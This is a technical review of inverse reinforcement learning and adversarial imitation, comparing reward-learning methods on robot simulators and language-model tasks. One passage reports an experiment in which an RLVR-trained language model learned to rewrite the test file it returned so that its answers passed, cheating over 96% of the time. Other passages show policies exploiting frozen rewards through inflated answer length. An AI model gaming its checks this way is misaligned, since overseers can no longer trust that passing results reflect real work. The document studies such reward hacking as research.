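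Chen and colleagues tested PIRO on a 7×7 grid whose true reward was minus the distance to a target. The recovered reward looked very similar to the true one, and PIRO's policy scored −8.48, compared with −9.24 for the expert. Both scores come from the original grid, so they don't test transfer. To test that, they learned a reward in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, then trained a policy on it with wind added. The new policy generally landed well but sometimes failed. The published pictures don't include a policy trained on the true reward in the same wind, so it's unclear whether the learned reward or the wind caused the failures.

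### Inferring what a person values

Human demonstrators add another problem, because they may hold false beliefs or plan in ways that don't fit the model. Suppose the driver with $x=1$ and $y=1$ wrongly believes that there will be no fare on half of airport trips. The driver will choose the local fare 63% of the time. A researcher who knows $x$ but assumes the driver's beliefs are correct will solve $1-0.9y=0.55$ and conclude that the airport fare is worth only 0.5 to the driver.

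A driver with correct beliefs who valued the fare at 0.5 would behave the same way. Their behavior would differ only when something else changed. For example, if an app showed that the airport always had fares, the mistaken driver would go there more often, but the model would predict no change. A wrong assumption about patience has a similar effect. If the driver's true discount is 0.5 and the researcher assumes 0.9, the airport fare appears to be worth 0.56 instead of 1.

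A good fit to the data can't rule out such mistakes. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* notes that its method returns a well-defined reward even when the person didn't choose the way the model assumes. So a reward that reproduces what someone does in one setting may not reflect what that person values. To separate values from beliefs, a researcher would need other evidence, such as the driver's own estimate of how often a trip to the airport leads to a fare.

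### When an approximate reward is good enough

A defender of IRL can reply that nobody needs the exact reward for a small change. For rewards that fit the original behaviour, we can work out how small the change must be. Suppose the learned reward is

$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')]-\Phi(s),$$

where the expectation uses the old dynamics. In the new environment, harmless shaping would use the new dynamics instead. The error in the reward is therefore

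$$\gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}[\Phi(s')]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[\Phi(s')]\big).$$

The error is zero wherever an action still has the same consequences as in training. If the error never exceeds $\epsilon$, a policy's return under the learned reward differs from its true return by at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$, apart from a constant shared by all policies. The policy that is best under the learned reward therefore has a true return at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$ below the best achievable. With $\gamma=0.99$ and errors of up to 0.02 per step, this loss is at most 4.

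How much of the environment has changed is therefore a poor guide to whether the learned reward will still work. A light wind affects every step of a landing but may barely alter the value of the state each action leads to. The locked door affects only one action in one cell, but the advantage reward there is wrong by 1, and the agent can collect that mistaken reward every time it pushes the door.

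The bound also assumes that the learned reward is accurate in every state the new policy might reach. After a bridge closes, for example, traffic may move to streets that few recorded drivers used, where the demonstrations provide little information about the reward.

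## Whether methods without an adversary imitate as well and as broadly

Many users never move a policy to a new environment, so they have little use for a transferable reward. They need a policy that earns nearly as much return as the expert and keeps the expert's range of behaviour.

### How errors grow on long tasks

Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, bounded the return that behavioural cloning and GAIL can lose. With a discount $\gamma$, the weights on future rewards add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is called the effective horizon. Cloning's bound grows with the square of this horizon, while GAIL's grows only in proportion to it. *A Contraction Approach to Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives versions with explicit constants. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, they simplify to

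$$\text{cloning: }\frac{\sqrt{\epsilon_{\text{BC}}/2}}{(1-\gamma)^2},\qquad \text{GAIL: }\frac{\sqrt{2\,\epsilon_{\text{GAIL}}}}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $\epsilon_{\text{BC}}$ is the forward KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the policy's, averaged over the states the expert visits, and $\epsilon_{\text{GAIL}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the expert's occupancy measure and the policy's. In the table, both errors are 0.0002.

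| Discount | Highest possible return | Cloning loses at most | GAIL loses at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100 | 2 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20 |

At a discount of 0.99, cloning's bound already allows the policy to lose everything.

However, the two errors measure different things, and the same policy can have a small cloning error and a much larger occupancy error. Suppose the expert earns 1 per step by repeating the correct action, and the policy makes a mistake on 1% of steps and earns nothing after the first one. With $\gamma=0.99$, the policy loses about half the expert's return. Its cloning error is only 0.01, but its occupancy error is 0.22, because the occupancy measure includes the consequences of each mistake. The linear bound therefore shows that a small occupancy error gives a better guarantee on return than an equally small cloning error, but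 it doesn't show that GAIL will achieve a small occupancy error. Xu and colleagues say that their result doesn't make GAIL better overall. *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) adds that GAIL has to interact with the environment to reduce its occupancy error.

The linear bound also holds without an adversary, for any method that brings the occupancy measures equally close. Successor feature matching has a similar guarantee. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the features, with a weight vector of length at most $B$, the policy's return is at most $B\lVert\Delta\rVert$ below the expert's, where $\Delta$ is the gap between their discounted feature totals. With $B=2$ and a gap of length 0.5, the shortfall is at most 1.

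The features must be rich enough to express the true reward. GAIL has the same limitation in practice. For a discriminator of limited capacity, Xu's group had to assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of functions the discriminator can represent.

Xu's group also tested the methods on three simulated robots, with three expert trajectories and three random seeds. Cloning fell behind GAIL, and possibly AIRL, as the horizon grew, but it was competitive when it had many demonstrations.

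### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that cloning can avoid the quadratic growth if it minimises the usual loss, $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$. For deterministic experts, they assume that the set of available policies includes the expert's and that the policy uses the same parameters at every time step. Under these assumptions, the share of the return that cloning can lose with a given number of demonstrations doesn't grow with the length of the task.

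This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound, which holds the error per step fixed as the task gets longer. Foster and colleagues instead fix the number of demonstrations, and longer demonstrations contain more evidence. In a 100-step task, a candidate policy that makes a mistake on 1% of steps would reproduce one demonstration with probability $0.99^{100}\approx 37\%$, and all ten of a set of ten with probability about 0.004%. The correct policy reproduces all ten with certainty, so the demonstrations are about 23,000 times as likely under it. In a 1,000-step task, an error rate of 0.1% would do similar damage, and ten demonstrations would be almost as strong evidence against it.

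The quadratic growth returns if the policy has separate parameters for each time step, because evidence from one step then no longer helps with the others. It is also unavoidable in the worst case if the expert chooses randomly, although Foster's group proved linear growth under an extra condition similar to being able to recover from mistakes. The result is therefore weakest for varied demonstrations, where mode collapse matters most, because these often come from an expert who does different things in the same state.

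Foster's group also proved that querying the expert during training, as DAgger does, cannot improve on cloning without further assumptions about the policies. This leaves open whether GAIL can improve on cloning, because GAIL gathers large amounts of experience without querying the expert.

In experiments with a simulated walker and the Atari game BeamRider, the share of return that cloning lost did not increase with the horizon. Cloning can still perform badly at every horizon with very little data, as it did in the next two comparisons.

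### Head-to-head results on simulated robots

Jain and colleagues compared successor feature matching with five other methods on ten tasks from the DeepMind Control suite, a set of simulated robots. Each method received one demonstration from a trained policy and could take a million steps in the environment. They repeated every run with ten seeds. All episodes lasted exactly 1,000 steps, which rules out survival bias.

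Three of the other methods were adversarial. GAIfO is a version of GAIL whose discriminator compares pairs of successive states. Moment matching, a general framework that Swamy and colleagues published in 2021, was used here with a discriminator that compares single states. OPOLO combines a discriminator with a model that infers the expert's actions. The table shows the published returns, averaged over each robot's tasks. The last column shows the standard deviation between seeds, averaged over all ten tasks.

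| Method | Cheetah (2 tasks) | Quadruped (4 tasks) | Walker (4 tasks) | Spread between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor feature matching | 797 | 793 | 834 | 62 |
| GAIfO | 831 | 564 | 709 | 214 |
| Moment matching | 839 | 630 | 511 | 196 |
| OPOLO | 833 | 315 | 801 | 89 |
| IQ-Learn | 4 | 240 | 63 | 21 |
| Behavioural cloning | 224 | 168 | 67 | 44 |

Successor feature matching had the highest mean return on six of the ten tasks, and an adversarial method had the highest on the other four. Successor feature matching had its biggest advantage on the quadruped, while all three adversarial methods did slightly better than it on the cheetah. It was also more consistent between seeds than any of them. It didn't use the expert's actions, which cloning and IQ-Learn received.

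Jain's group ran the whole comparison, but they took care with the adversarial baselines. They wrote their own versions of GAIfO and moment matching, gave them the same reinforcement-learning algorithm that their method used (TD7), and added a gradient penalty, a decaying learning rate and an optimiser designed for adversarial training. For OPOLO, they used the official code. When they replaced TD7 with its weaker predecessor, TD3, the average score on the quadruped fell from 564 to 289 for GAIfO and from 630 to 267 for moment matching, while successor feature matching scored 826. On the walker, GAIfO did about as well with TD3 as with TD7.

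All these methods differ in several ways at once, so another of Jain's experiments is a better test of the adversary. It kept successor feature matching but trained the features to separate the expert from the policy, instead of to predict the next state. The average return over the ten tasks fell from 810 to 731, and the average spread between seeds rose from 62 to 190. The adversarial features did better on three tasks, including two of the four with the quadruped. This suggests that an adversary makes training less reliable but sometimes produces more useful features.

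Chen and colleagues compared PIRO with twelve other methods on nine tasks, with five runs each. Every method received one expert trajectory on eight of the tasks and ten on the other. Here are the average returns for some of the methods on the five standard robots. ML-IRL is maximum-likelihood IRL, and DAC is the discriminator-actor-critic method of Kostrikov and colleagues.

| Method | Ant | Humanoid | Walker | Hopper | Half-Cheetah |
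|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 5926 | 5501 | 5525 | 3633 | 12266 |
| PIRO | 5967 | 5955 | 5644 | 3362 | 12587 |
| ML-IRL | 5383 | 5573 | 4795 | 3316 | 11873 |
| IQ-Learn | 3590 | 1848 | 3023 | 3425 | 3826 |
| GAIL | 997 | 508 | 4158 | 3536 | 1299 |
| AIRL | 991 | 281 | 73 | 14 | 2251 |
| DAC | 924 | 76 | −3 | 3322 | 9645 |
| CSIL | 421 | not run | 686 | 7 | −107 |
| Behavioural cloning | 1632 | 418 | 384 | 1034 | 221 |

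PIRO and ML-IRL, which both maximise the likelihood of the demonstrations through an explicit reward, came close to the expert or beat it on every robot. Neither GAIL nor AIRL did so consistently, though GAIL had the highest score of all thirteen methods on Hopper.

The adversarial scores may not show these methods at their best. Five of the thirteen methods scored between 920 and 1,000 on the simulated ant, which earns one point per step for staying upright, for up to 1,000 steps, so these scores probably mean that it hardly moved. In experiments by Ghasemipour and colleagues with four demonstrations, AIRL scored 6024 on a simulated ant. Chen's group used the same batch size and number of training steps for every method, but otherwise kept each method's original settings. This equalises the computing budget, but it could hurt methods whose other settings depended on the old values.

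Some non-adversarial methods also did badly. f-IRL scored lower than GAIL on all five robots, even though Chen's group used the same demonstrations as the original f-IRL experiments. CSIL, whose reward can stay fixed, did worse than plain cloning on three of the four robots the group tested it on. This is surprising because CSIL starts from a clone. The result could reflect the shortage of demonstrations or a problem with the setup.

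On the harder tasks, PIRO scored highest among the methods but below the expert. It scored 25.7, 9.4 and 8.8 in three mazes where the expert scored 35.6, 26.9 and 11.5. In a task where a robot hand manipulates a pen, PIRO scored 254 and the expert 1,063. Behavioural cloning was second to PIRO with 44, and every other method that ran had a negative score.

Both groups independently tested IQ-Learn, which neither had invented. It did slightly worse than cloning on average in Jain's comparison but far better on all five robots in Chen's. The simulators and experts differed, and IQ-Learn's results may also depend heavily on its implementation, since Al-Hafez and colleagues found that its working code departed from its theory for stability. Each group was also testing its own new method. A more neutral comparison would tune all the methods in a common setup, as Arulkumaran and Lillrank did in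 2021.

The best non-adversarial methods can therefore imitate at least as well as the adversarial baselines in these tests, and successor feature matching did so more reliably. But the large differences among the non-adversarial methods show that removing the adversary isn't enough to make imitation work.

### Whether collapse disappears with the adversary

Some non-adversarial methods keep reverse KL, the divergence that favours narrow policies. Arenz and Neumann's O-NAIL minimises it by design. The likelihood-based methods correspond to forward KL, which should in principle encourage them to cover everything the expert does. Chen's group also counts SQIL among these methods.

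On robots with continuous actions, however, PIRO, ML-IRL and IQ-Learn still minimise a reverse KL when they train the policy. They use versions of soft actor-critic, which maximises reward plus entropy and so minimises the reverse KL between the policy and the distribution that the reward defines. The usual soft actor-critic policy also has a single peak in each state. If the reward is equally high for steering left and right around a tree, the best single-peaked policy may choose just one side.

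Cloning with a single-peaked policy blends the modes instead of collapsing to one, which is more dangerous here. The policy spreads probability over steering to either side of the tree and over the directions in between, so it sometimes steers straight at the tree.

Even mode cycling can occur without a classifier. Suppose a deterministic policy always chooses the side with the higher reward. After each round, the algorithm changes each side's reward by $\eta$ times the expert's share minus the policy's share, as in the maximum-likelihood gradient. If the policy goes left, the left reward falls by $0.5\eta$ and the right reward rises by $0.5\eta$. If the rewards started equal, the policy goes right in the next round, and the changes reverse. It alternates forever, however small $\eta$ is, because it can never split its trips evenly. A policy that can randomise avoids this if the updates are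 small enough.

A frozen reward stops this kind of cycling, but it also can't push a collapsed policy back towards the side it has abandoned.

Jain's group found that a policy can lose variety even without an adversary. Their main experiments used deterministic policies, but they also tried a policy that draws its actions from one normal distribution per state. They gave that version an entropy bonus to keep it from quickly becoming almost deterministic. Its average return was 775, compared with 810 for the main version, so keeping some randomness lowered the return only slightly. They acknowledge that their method doesn't solve the exploration problem, so it can still miss behaviours that the policy never tries.

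### The few measurements of range

Jain's and Chen's groups report only return in their main comparisons, and a single trajectory from one trained policy contains very little variety for an imitator to lose.

Chen's group measured a range of behaviour in one experiment, which modelled meerkats in a zoo. The data came from twenty 12-minute videos in which annotators had labelled every visible animal's location and behaviour. The model's 25 possible actions were 15 behaviours, such as foraging, and 10 moves between zones of the enclosure. Its inputs were the animal's zone and the number of other meerkats nearby. The researchers split the recordings into sequences of 30 steps and assumed that all the animals followed the same policy.

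They then compared how often real and simulated meerkats visited each zone. PIRO had the lowest error, while AIRL and IQ-Learn had low but noticeably higher errors. This is evidence that PIRO reproduced the distribution of visits better, but AIRL's low error suggests that its adversary had not caused a severe collapse. The policies chose from a short list of actions and could give several of them high probability at once, so this experiment avoids the problem of single-peaked policies.

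Visit frequencies are still an incomplete measure. A model could visit every zone as often as the animals do but move between them in unrealistic sequences, like the taxi policy that switched roads at the bridge. They also don't measure whether the model foraged or kept watch in each zone. This experiment is therefore some evidence that non-adversarial methods preserve more of the expert's range, but not enough to establish it.

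### What each approach costs

Removing the adversary doesn't remove the need to interact with the environment. In Jain's experiments, successor feature matching learned faster than the leading adversarial methods, but it could take as many steps as adversarial methods do. PIRO needs fresh behaviour from the current policy, which Chen's group list as a limitation. On Half-Cheetah, DAC learned faster than PIRO at first, but PIRO later overtook it. PIRO also took 96 to 178 seconds per training iteration, compared with 3 to 14 for GAIL and 5 to 8 for AIRL. Chen's group argue that PIRO compensates by needing fewer iterations.

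Adversarial methods need careful tuning. Xu's group found that GAIL worked better with a gradient penalty of strength 0.1 or 1 than with no penalty or a strength of 10. Successor feature matching worked without a gradient penalty or a special optimiser, but it was very sensitive to the choice of features. On the quadruped, it averaged 793 with features trained to predict the next state, but only 155 with features trained to identify the action taken between two states.

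PIRO's results changed little when Chen's group varied the target size of its reward updates between 0.1 and 1. But the penalty that theoretically guarantees steady improvement is far too large to be practical. On CartPole, a simple pole-balancing task, the theoretical penalty constant is about 111,000. PIRO earned a return of 19 with that constant, and 314 when it adjusted the constant between 0.001 and 10.

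Cloning is the simplest choice when the policy can't interact with the environment during training. Some non-adversarial methods, such as CSIL, can also train offline, but IRL's advantage over cloning comes largely from training the policy in states outside the demonstrations. Doing this offline requires a model of the environment.

An adversary may help build such a model. Xu's group trained one model with a GAIL-style discriminator, which compared real and predicted transitions, and another by ordinary supervised learning, using 20 recorded trajectories for each. On all three simulated robots they tested, the adversarial model more accurately estimated the return of the policy that had collected the data. In their error bound, the contribution of the model's error grows linearly with the horizon, but the error from evaluating a different policy still grows with the square of the horizon.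 The adversarial model's advantage therefore helps less as an imitator moves away from the recorded behaviour.

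## What language-model experiments show about updating or freezing the reward

Training a policy outside the demonstrations is easier with a language model than with a robot. A robot needs a simulator or a model of its surroundings, but a language model's environment is just the text it has written so far. Each new token (a word or part of a word) extends that text in a known way, so the policy can train on text it generates.

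### From single steps to whole answers

Researchers can treat each token as an action and the preceding text as the state. The four methods that provide most of the evidence here, RARO, VARL, RAL and PARED, instead treat the prompt $x$ as the only state and the complete answer $y$ as one action. The demonstrations are texts, and the discriminator is usually another language model. Because it receives the whole answer, it can detect a beginning and an end that don't fit together, which a step-by-step discriminator could miss in the earlier taxi example. Fu and colleagues found that whole-trajectory discriminators overfit on simulated robots. Overfitting may be less of a problem for language models because they have already learned a great deal about text.

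The main comparison is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, such as whether a number is correct or code passes its tests, and returns a reward. RLVR doesn't require learning a reward, but someone has to write the checker. In several experiments, the researchers withheld the checker during training and used it only to measure how well the policy had learned.

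Many of these policies write out reasoning before they answer. The demonstrations usually contain only final answers, so the discriminator doesn't receive the reasoning. The policy has to learn by trial and error which reasoning leads to expert-like answers. Supervised fine-tuning on the same demonstrations gives the policy no reasoning to copy.

All four methods train the policy with versions of group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. The standard version then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one answer out of four earns 1 and the others earn 0, the first gets 1.73 and the rest get −0.58. If all four earn the same reward, the group provides no training signal.

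This division affects how a policy recovers a behaviour it has nearly lost. Suppose experts answer a prompt in two ways equally often, but the policy uses the second way only 1% of the time. About 92% of groups of eight answers will not contain it. If it appears once and the other seven answers share a lower reward, its scaled reward is 2.65, whether the gap is 0.6 or 0.006. The division therefore strengthens the signal to restore a rare behaviour, but it also magnifies tiny errors in the reward.

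The methods also penalise the KL divergence from a reference policy, usually the policy that training started from. Small errors in the reward can outweigh this penalty, as with the similar penalty in CSIL. If the penalty has a weight of 0.01 and two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, an answer whose reward is 0.1 higher becomes $e^{0.1/0.01}\approx 22{,}000$ times as likely as the other under the best policy.

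None of the four discriminators takes the policy's probability as an input, so they resemble GAIL's discriminator more than AIRL's. Like GAIL's, they would retain no reward once the policy matched the demonstrations perfectly. These experiments are therefore better evidence about training a policy than about recovering a reward to use elsewhere.

### Using demonstrations without an adversarial game

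Inverse-RLignment (Sun and van der Schaar, 2024) avoids alternating updates. As Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) describe it in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, the method first fine-tunes a language model on the demonstrations, then trains a classifier to separate the fine-tuned model's answers from the original model's. Using the fine-tuned model's answers instead of the demonstrations reduces the risk that the classifier only learns to recognise who wrote the text. The method then freezes the classifier and uses it to choose the best of several answers from the fine-tuned model.

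Selecting answers puts much less pressure on a frozen reward than training a policy on it. Choosing the highest-scoring of 16 answers makes any particular answer at most 16 times as likely, however high its score. If the policy produces a badly overrated answer once in a million attempts, selection will return it at most once in about 60,000.

This also limits the possible improvement. Wiliński and colleagues tested selection with PARED, their own method, which also learns a reward by classification. On held-out data, its classifiers ranked the expert's answer above the policy's 83% of the time when the answers were written for adults and 91% when they were written for children. But the candidate PARED selected from 16 beat a randomly chosen one in only 58.2% of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie. Wiliński and colleagues found that recognising the expert's answers is easier than choosing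 among one model's answers to the same prompt, particularly when those answers are similar.

Wulfmeier and colleagues (2024) applied IQ-Learn to text as an alternative to likelihood training. Energy-based fine-tuning, by Jelassi and colleagues (2026), is closer to successor feature matching. It takes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model and rewards the policy for matching the demonstrations' average features for each prompt. A formula derives the reward from these averages, so the method needs no classifier. In practice, it also uses the supervised fine-tuning loss.

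*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) objects that fixed features limit what such a method can match, whereas a discriminator can find differences that nobody specified in advance. But adversarially trained features made Jain and colleagues' results on simulated robots less reliable.

### A discriminator that can declare a tie

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) presents RARO, which trains one language model as both the policy and the discriminator. In an early version, the discriminator labelled one answer at a time as coming from the expert or the policy, and the policy earned a reward of 1 whenever the label was "expert". If the policy matches the expert, the discriminator can only guess, so each answer's reward is random. Cai and colleagues found that this made the rewards much noisier.

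RARO instead shows the discriminator an expert answer and a policy answer to the same question, and lets it declare a tie. On the two mathematical tasks, a tie gave the discriminator a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. If the discriminator can identify the expert's answer with probability $p$, choosing an answer gives it an average reward of $p$, so a tie is better when $p$ is below 0.55. The policy then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. During training, the discriminator came to declare a tie in about 70% of comparisons.

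The table compares RARO with supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. DeepMath is a collection of mathematics problems. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the policy's poem to the original human poem. Model sizes are in billions of parameters (B).

| Task | Policy size | Fine-tuning | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
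| Countdown | 1.5B | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 35.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7B | 5.9% | 25.0% | no checker |

RARO performs nearly as well as RLVR on Countdown, where checking an answer is easy. The gap is wider on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem.

Cai's group also removed parts of RARO one at a time, using the smaller model on DeepMath. Removing the replay buffer of old answers lowered accuracy the most, from 41.3% to 35.4%, which is about the same as supervised fine-tuning. Accuracy fell to 35.9% without the discriminator's reasoning, 36.9% without pairwise comparison and 38.6% without ties. Using separate models for the policy and discriminator gave 39.4%, but each score has a margin of error of about 1.9 points, so that difference may be due to chance.

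Without replay, the discriminator's reward began to swing widely after about 300 training steps, and the discriminator eventually output only ties. Cai's group believe the policy was cycling through patterns the discriminator could no longer detect. This looks like mode cycling, but their evidence is the reward curve, and they didn't count the kinds of answer the policy gave. On poetry, rewards oscillated even with replay. They suggest this may be because poetry has several equally good styles, but they didn't measure the variety of the poems.

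The discriminator was still useful after training. Using it to choose among 16 answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament raised the 7B model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. However, Cai's group note that discriminators from different points in training may rank answers very differently, so anyone keeping the reward must decide which version to trust.

### Combining a discriminator with a checker

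VARL, a method from Damani and colleagues, multiplies the discriminator's output by the checker's reward, so an answer that fails the check receives no reward, however human it looks. In a bug-fixing task, VARL raised accuracy from 50% to 65% and kept its edits about as small as those of human programmers. RLVR was similarly accurate but often rewrote the whole program.

Training on the discriminator alone kept the edits small but didn't improve accuracy. The discriminator learned the visible style of a human fix more easily than whether the fix worked. Methods without a checker may have the same problem.

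Damani's group also tested a task with a flawed checker. The policy had to solve an arithmetic puzzle in one file and return a second file containing the test, so it could earn the reward by changing the test. The policy trained with RLVR learned to do this almost every time, and its cheating rate stayed above 96% even with the strongest KL penalty they tried. VARL raised true accuracy from about 20% to 60%, and its policy cheated only 1% of the time.

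Ten percent of the demonstrations cheated, so VARL didn't succeed simply by imitating them. If the policy cheats on 1% of prompts, an ideal discriminator outputs about $0.10/(0.10+0.01)\approx0.91$ for a cheating answer and $0.90/(0.90+0.99)\approx0.48$ for an honest one. This would push the policy to cheat more until its cheating rate matched that of the demonstrations. The actual discriminator didn't have this effect, so VARL appears to have dropped a rare mode of the demonstrations. Losing the cheating was desirable here, but a method that drops rare behaviour could also lose something valuable.

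### Larger discriminators

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) introduces RAL, which trains a separate discriminator to classify answers as reference or generated. The discriminator can be much larger than the policy, and the probability it assigns to "reference" is the policy's only reward. To keep the discriminator from getting too far ahead of the policy, RAL skips its updates while its recent accuracy is above a threshold, usually 75%.

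Bou and colleagues tested RAL on multiplying four-digit numbers, a version of the Countdown coding task, and converting a text description of a molecule's structure into its chemical formula. The table gives accuracy for multiplication and chemistry, and average reward for Countdown. The smaller discriminator is the same size as the policy.

| Task and policy size | RAL, smaller discriminator | RAL, larger discriminator | RLVR | Fine-tuning |
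|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication, 0.6B | 0.861 | 0.949 (4B) | 0.938 | 0.005 |
| Countdown, 1.7B | 0.718 | 0.878 (32B) | 0.858 | 0.449 |
| Chemistry, 8B | 0.773 | 0.816 (32B) | 0.679 | 0.945 |

Larger discriminators gave better results on all three tasks and may also explain how RAL could beat an exact checker in chemistry. If every answer in a group is wrong, a checker that returns only 0 or 1 provides no signal, while the discriminator can still score some wrong answers higher than others. In the experiments, answers with smaller errors tended to get higher scores.

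Bou's group trained RAL for longer than RLVR, which gives RAL an advantage in the comparison. They also reported each method's best result on the evaluation set, which tends to inflate all the scores somewhat.

Plain fine-tuning performed best on the chemistry task by a wide margin. Each molecule has one correct formula, so there is no variety to preserve, and each demonstration shows the policy exactly what to write, whereas RAL's policy only receives a score for its own attempts. On multiplication, fine-tuning failed almost completely because the model had to learn to output the product without written reasoning. An adversary is therefore more useful when the policy needs reasoning that the demonstrations leave out.

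Two related methods learn from richer data. GAD (Ye et al., 2025) trains a discriminator to distinguish a stronger model's answers from those of the model learning from it. R-AIRL (Fanconi et al., 2025) learns rewards for reasoning from expert reasoning and deliberately corrupted versions of it. This requires written expert reasoning but no checker.

### A fixed judge that preferred oysters

Another of Bou's experiments produced the most striking collapse. The policy had to write a believable research abstract without being given a topic. The demonstrations were 5,000 biomedical abstracts, so RAL's discriminator had to learn the subject from them and convey it through the reward. For comparison, Bou's group trained a second policy with a fixed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which compared each generated abstract with a real one and chose which was real.

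Haiku's reward rose steadily, but at the end of training 125 of 128 abstracts were about the effects of microplastics on Pacific oysters. Their wording varied, so a check for repeated phrases might have missed the collapse. They were also off topic, because Bou's group did not count environmental toxicology as biomedicine. RAL's policy learned to write biomedical abstracts almost every time. The variety of its topics, measured by the average distance between numerical representations of the texts, fell at first and then returned to about its starting level.

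An ideal discriminator, updated during training, would have lowered the reward for oyster abstracts as they became more common, as in the earlier example of drivers cutting across a forecourt. Haiku compared one pair at a time and its weights never changed, so it couldn't learn that the policy was repeating itself.

However, this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of freezing the reward, because the two judges differed in several other ways.

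| | Fixed judge | RAL's discriminator |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen3-14B |
| Input | One real and one generated abstract | One abstract |
| Information about the topic | Prompt stated that real abstracts were biomedical | Learned from examples |
| Reward | 0 or 1 | A probability |
| Trained on the demonstrations | No | Yes |

In the last row, Haiku gave rewards by following a prompt, so its reward was not learned from the demonstrations and then frozen. A copy of RAL's discriminator frozen partway through training might have done better or worse.

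Damani's story-writing experiment is a closer comparison. It trained two policies from the same fine-tuned model. The first was trained only on the reward from the "checker", a fixed language-model judge that chose between the policy's story and a human one. The second was trained on the judge's reward multiplied by the output of a discriminator that was updated during training. More than half of the first policy's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10% of human stories. Around 30% of its stories were overwritten, compared with almost none of the human ones.

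Adding the discriminator made the stories more varied and closer to the human distribution. Damani's group measured this by labelling 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre and pacing, then comparing how often each label appeared. The win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate from training on the judge alone. A stronger KL penalty also preserved some variety, but less than the discriminator did. The group didn't test a frozen discriminator, so some of the improvement could come from learning from human stories, rather than from updating the discriminator.

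### The same reward, frozen or updated

Wiliński and colleagues compared frozen and updated rewards under the same training recipe. PARED's discriminator is a small logistic model that uses eight features of an answer, along with their squares and products. Two features are helpfulness and harmlessness scores from another language model, five describe the answer's topics, and the last is the answer's length. The policy's reward is $\log D$.

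The demonstrations were 4,000 answers by GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children. The frozen version fitted its discriminators once, before training the policy. The updated version kept refitting them on the original data and recent answers. A separate language model then compared each trained policy's answers with the original model's. The table shows how often the trained policy won, excluding ties.

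| Features | Policy at the start | Frozen reward | Updated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| With length | Original model | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| With length | Fine-tuned model | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| Without length | Original model | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| Without length | Fine-tuned model | 83.7% | 84.6% |

The fine-tuned model already won 79.0% of comparisons before this training, so the frozen reward that included length made it considerably worse. Under that reward, its average answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, while the demonstrations averaged 532. With reward updates, the average rose only from 553 to 648.

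The discriminator's weights explain how this happened. For the adult audience, the terms in length and squared length would by themselves multiply the odds of an "expert" label by about 11 when an answer grew from 574 tokens to 1,480, though products of length with other features change the exact figure. By the end, the frozen discriminators ranked the policy's answers above the expert's about 92% of the time, even though the answers had become less like the demonstrations. This is an example of the false peaks that a fixed reward can have far from the data.

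Updating the reward corrected the error because the policy's long answers became examples of non-expert behaviour. Of the two policies that started from the fine-tuned model, the one with the updated reward won 84.2% of direct comparisons.

The failure didn't appear when training began from the original model. Answer lengths stayed close to the demonstrations whether the reward was updated or frozen, and a direct comparison between the two policies was inconclusive. The failure may have been absent because the frozen reward was better, but Wiliński's group didn't test this explanation. At the start of training, the discriminators ranked expert answers above the original model's 83% of the time, but above the fine-tuned model's only 52%. A reward frozen after fine-tuning may therefore have captured little more than accidental differences. The fine-tuned model's answers were already slightly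 longer than the demonstrations, yet that reward still favoured longer answers.

Removing length from the features also prevented the problem. The frozen and updated rewards then performed about equally well, so a frozen reward can work when the policy has no easy way to exploit it. But it is hard to know in advance which feature to remove, and updating the reward offers some protection against a mistake that the researchers haven't noticed.

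A fixed reward can do well even if it hasn't been fitted to the demonstrations. Wiliński's group also trained policies directly on the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. When training started from a fine-tuned model, this did worse than PARED on Qwen, the model in the table (73.8% against 85.8%), but better on Gemma (75.9% against 61.8%).

The PARED experiments measured how long the answers were and how good they were judged to be, but not how varied they were. They are strong evidence that a policy can exploit a frozen reward, at least in one setup, but they don't show that freezing the reward caused mode collapse.

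### Lasting collapse and moving targets

Length caused a different problem in one of Damani's story experiments, which updated the discriminator. When the discriminator received whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's stories repeatedly grew longer and then shorter. Giving the discriminator a summary of each story's plot, style and tone made training more stable and raised the checker's reward. In PARED's frozen version, by contrast, answers grew much longer and the reward could not reverse the trend.

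A frozen reward can therefore cause the policy to collapse lastingly onto behaviour that the reward scores too highly. Updating the reward can push the policy away from that behaviour, but the policy may then cycle between modes if the discriminator forgets earlier behaviour or relies on one cue at a time. RARO without replay is the clearest language-model example of this cycling.

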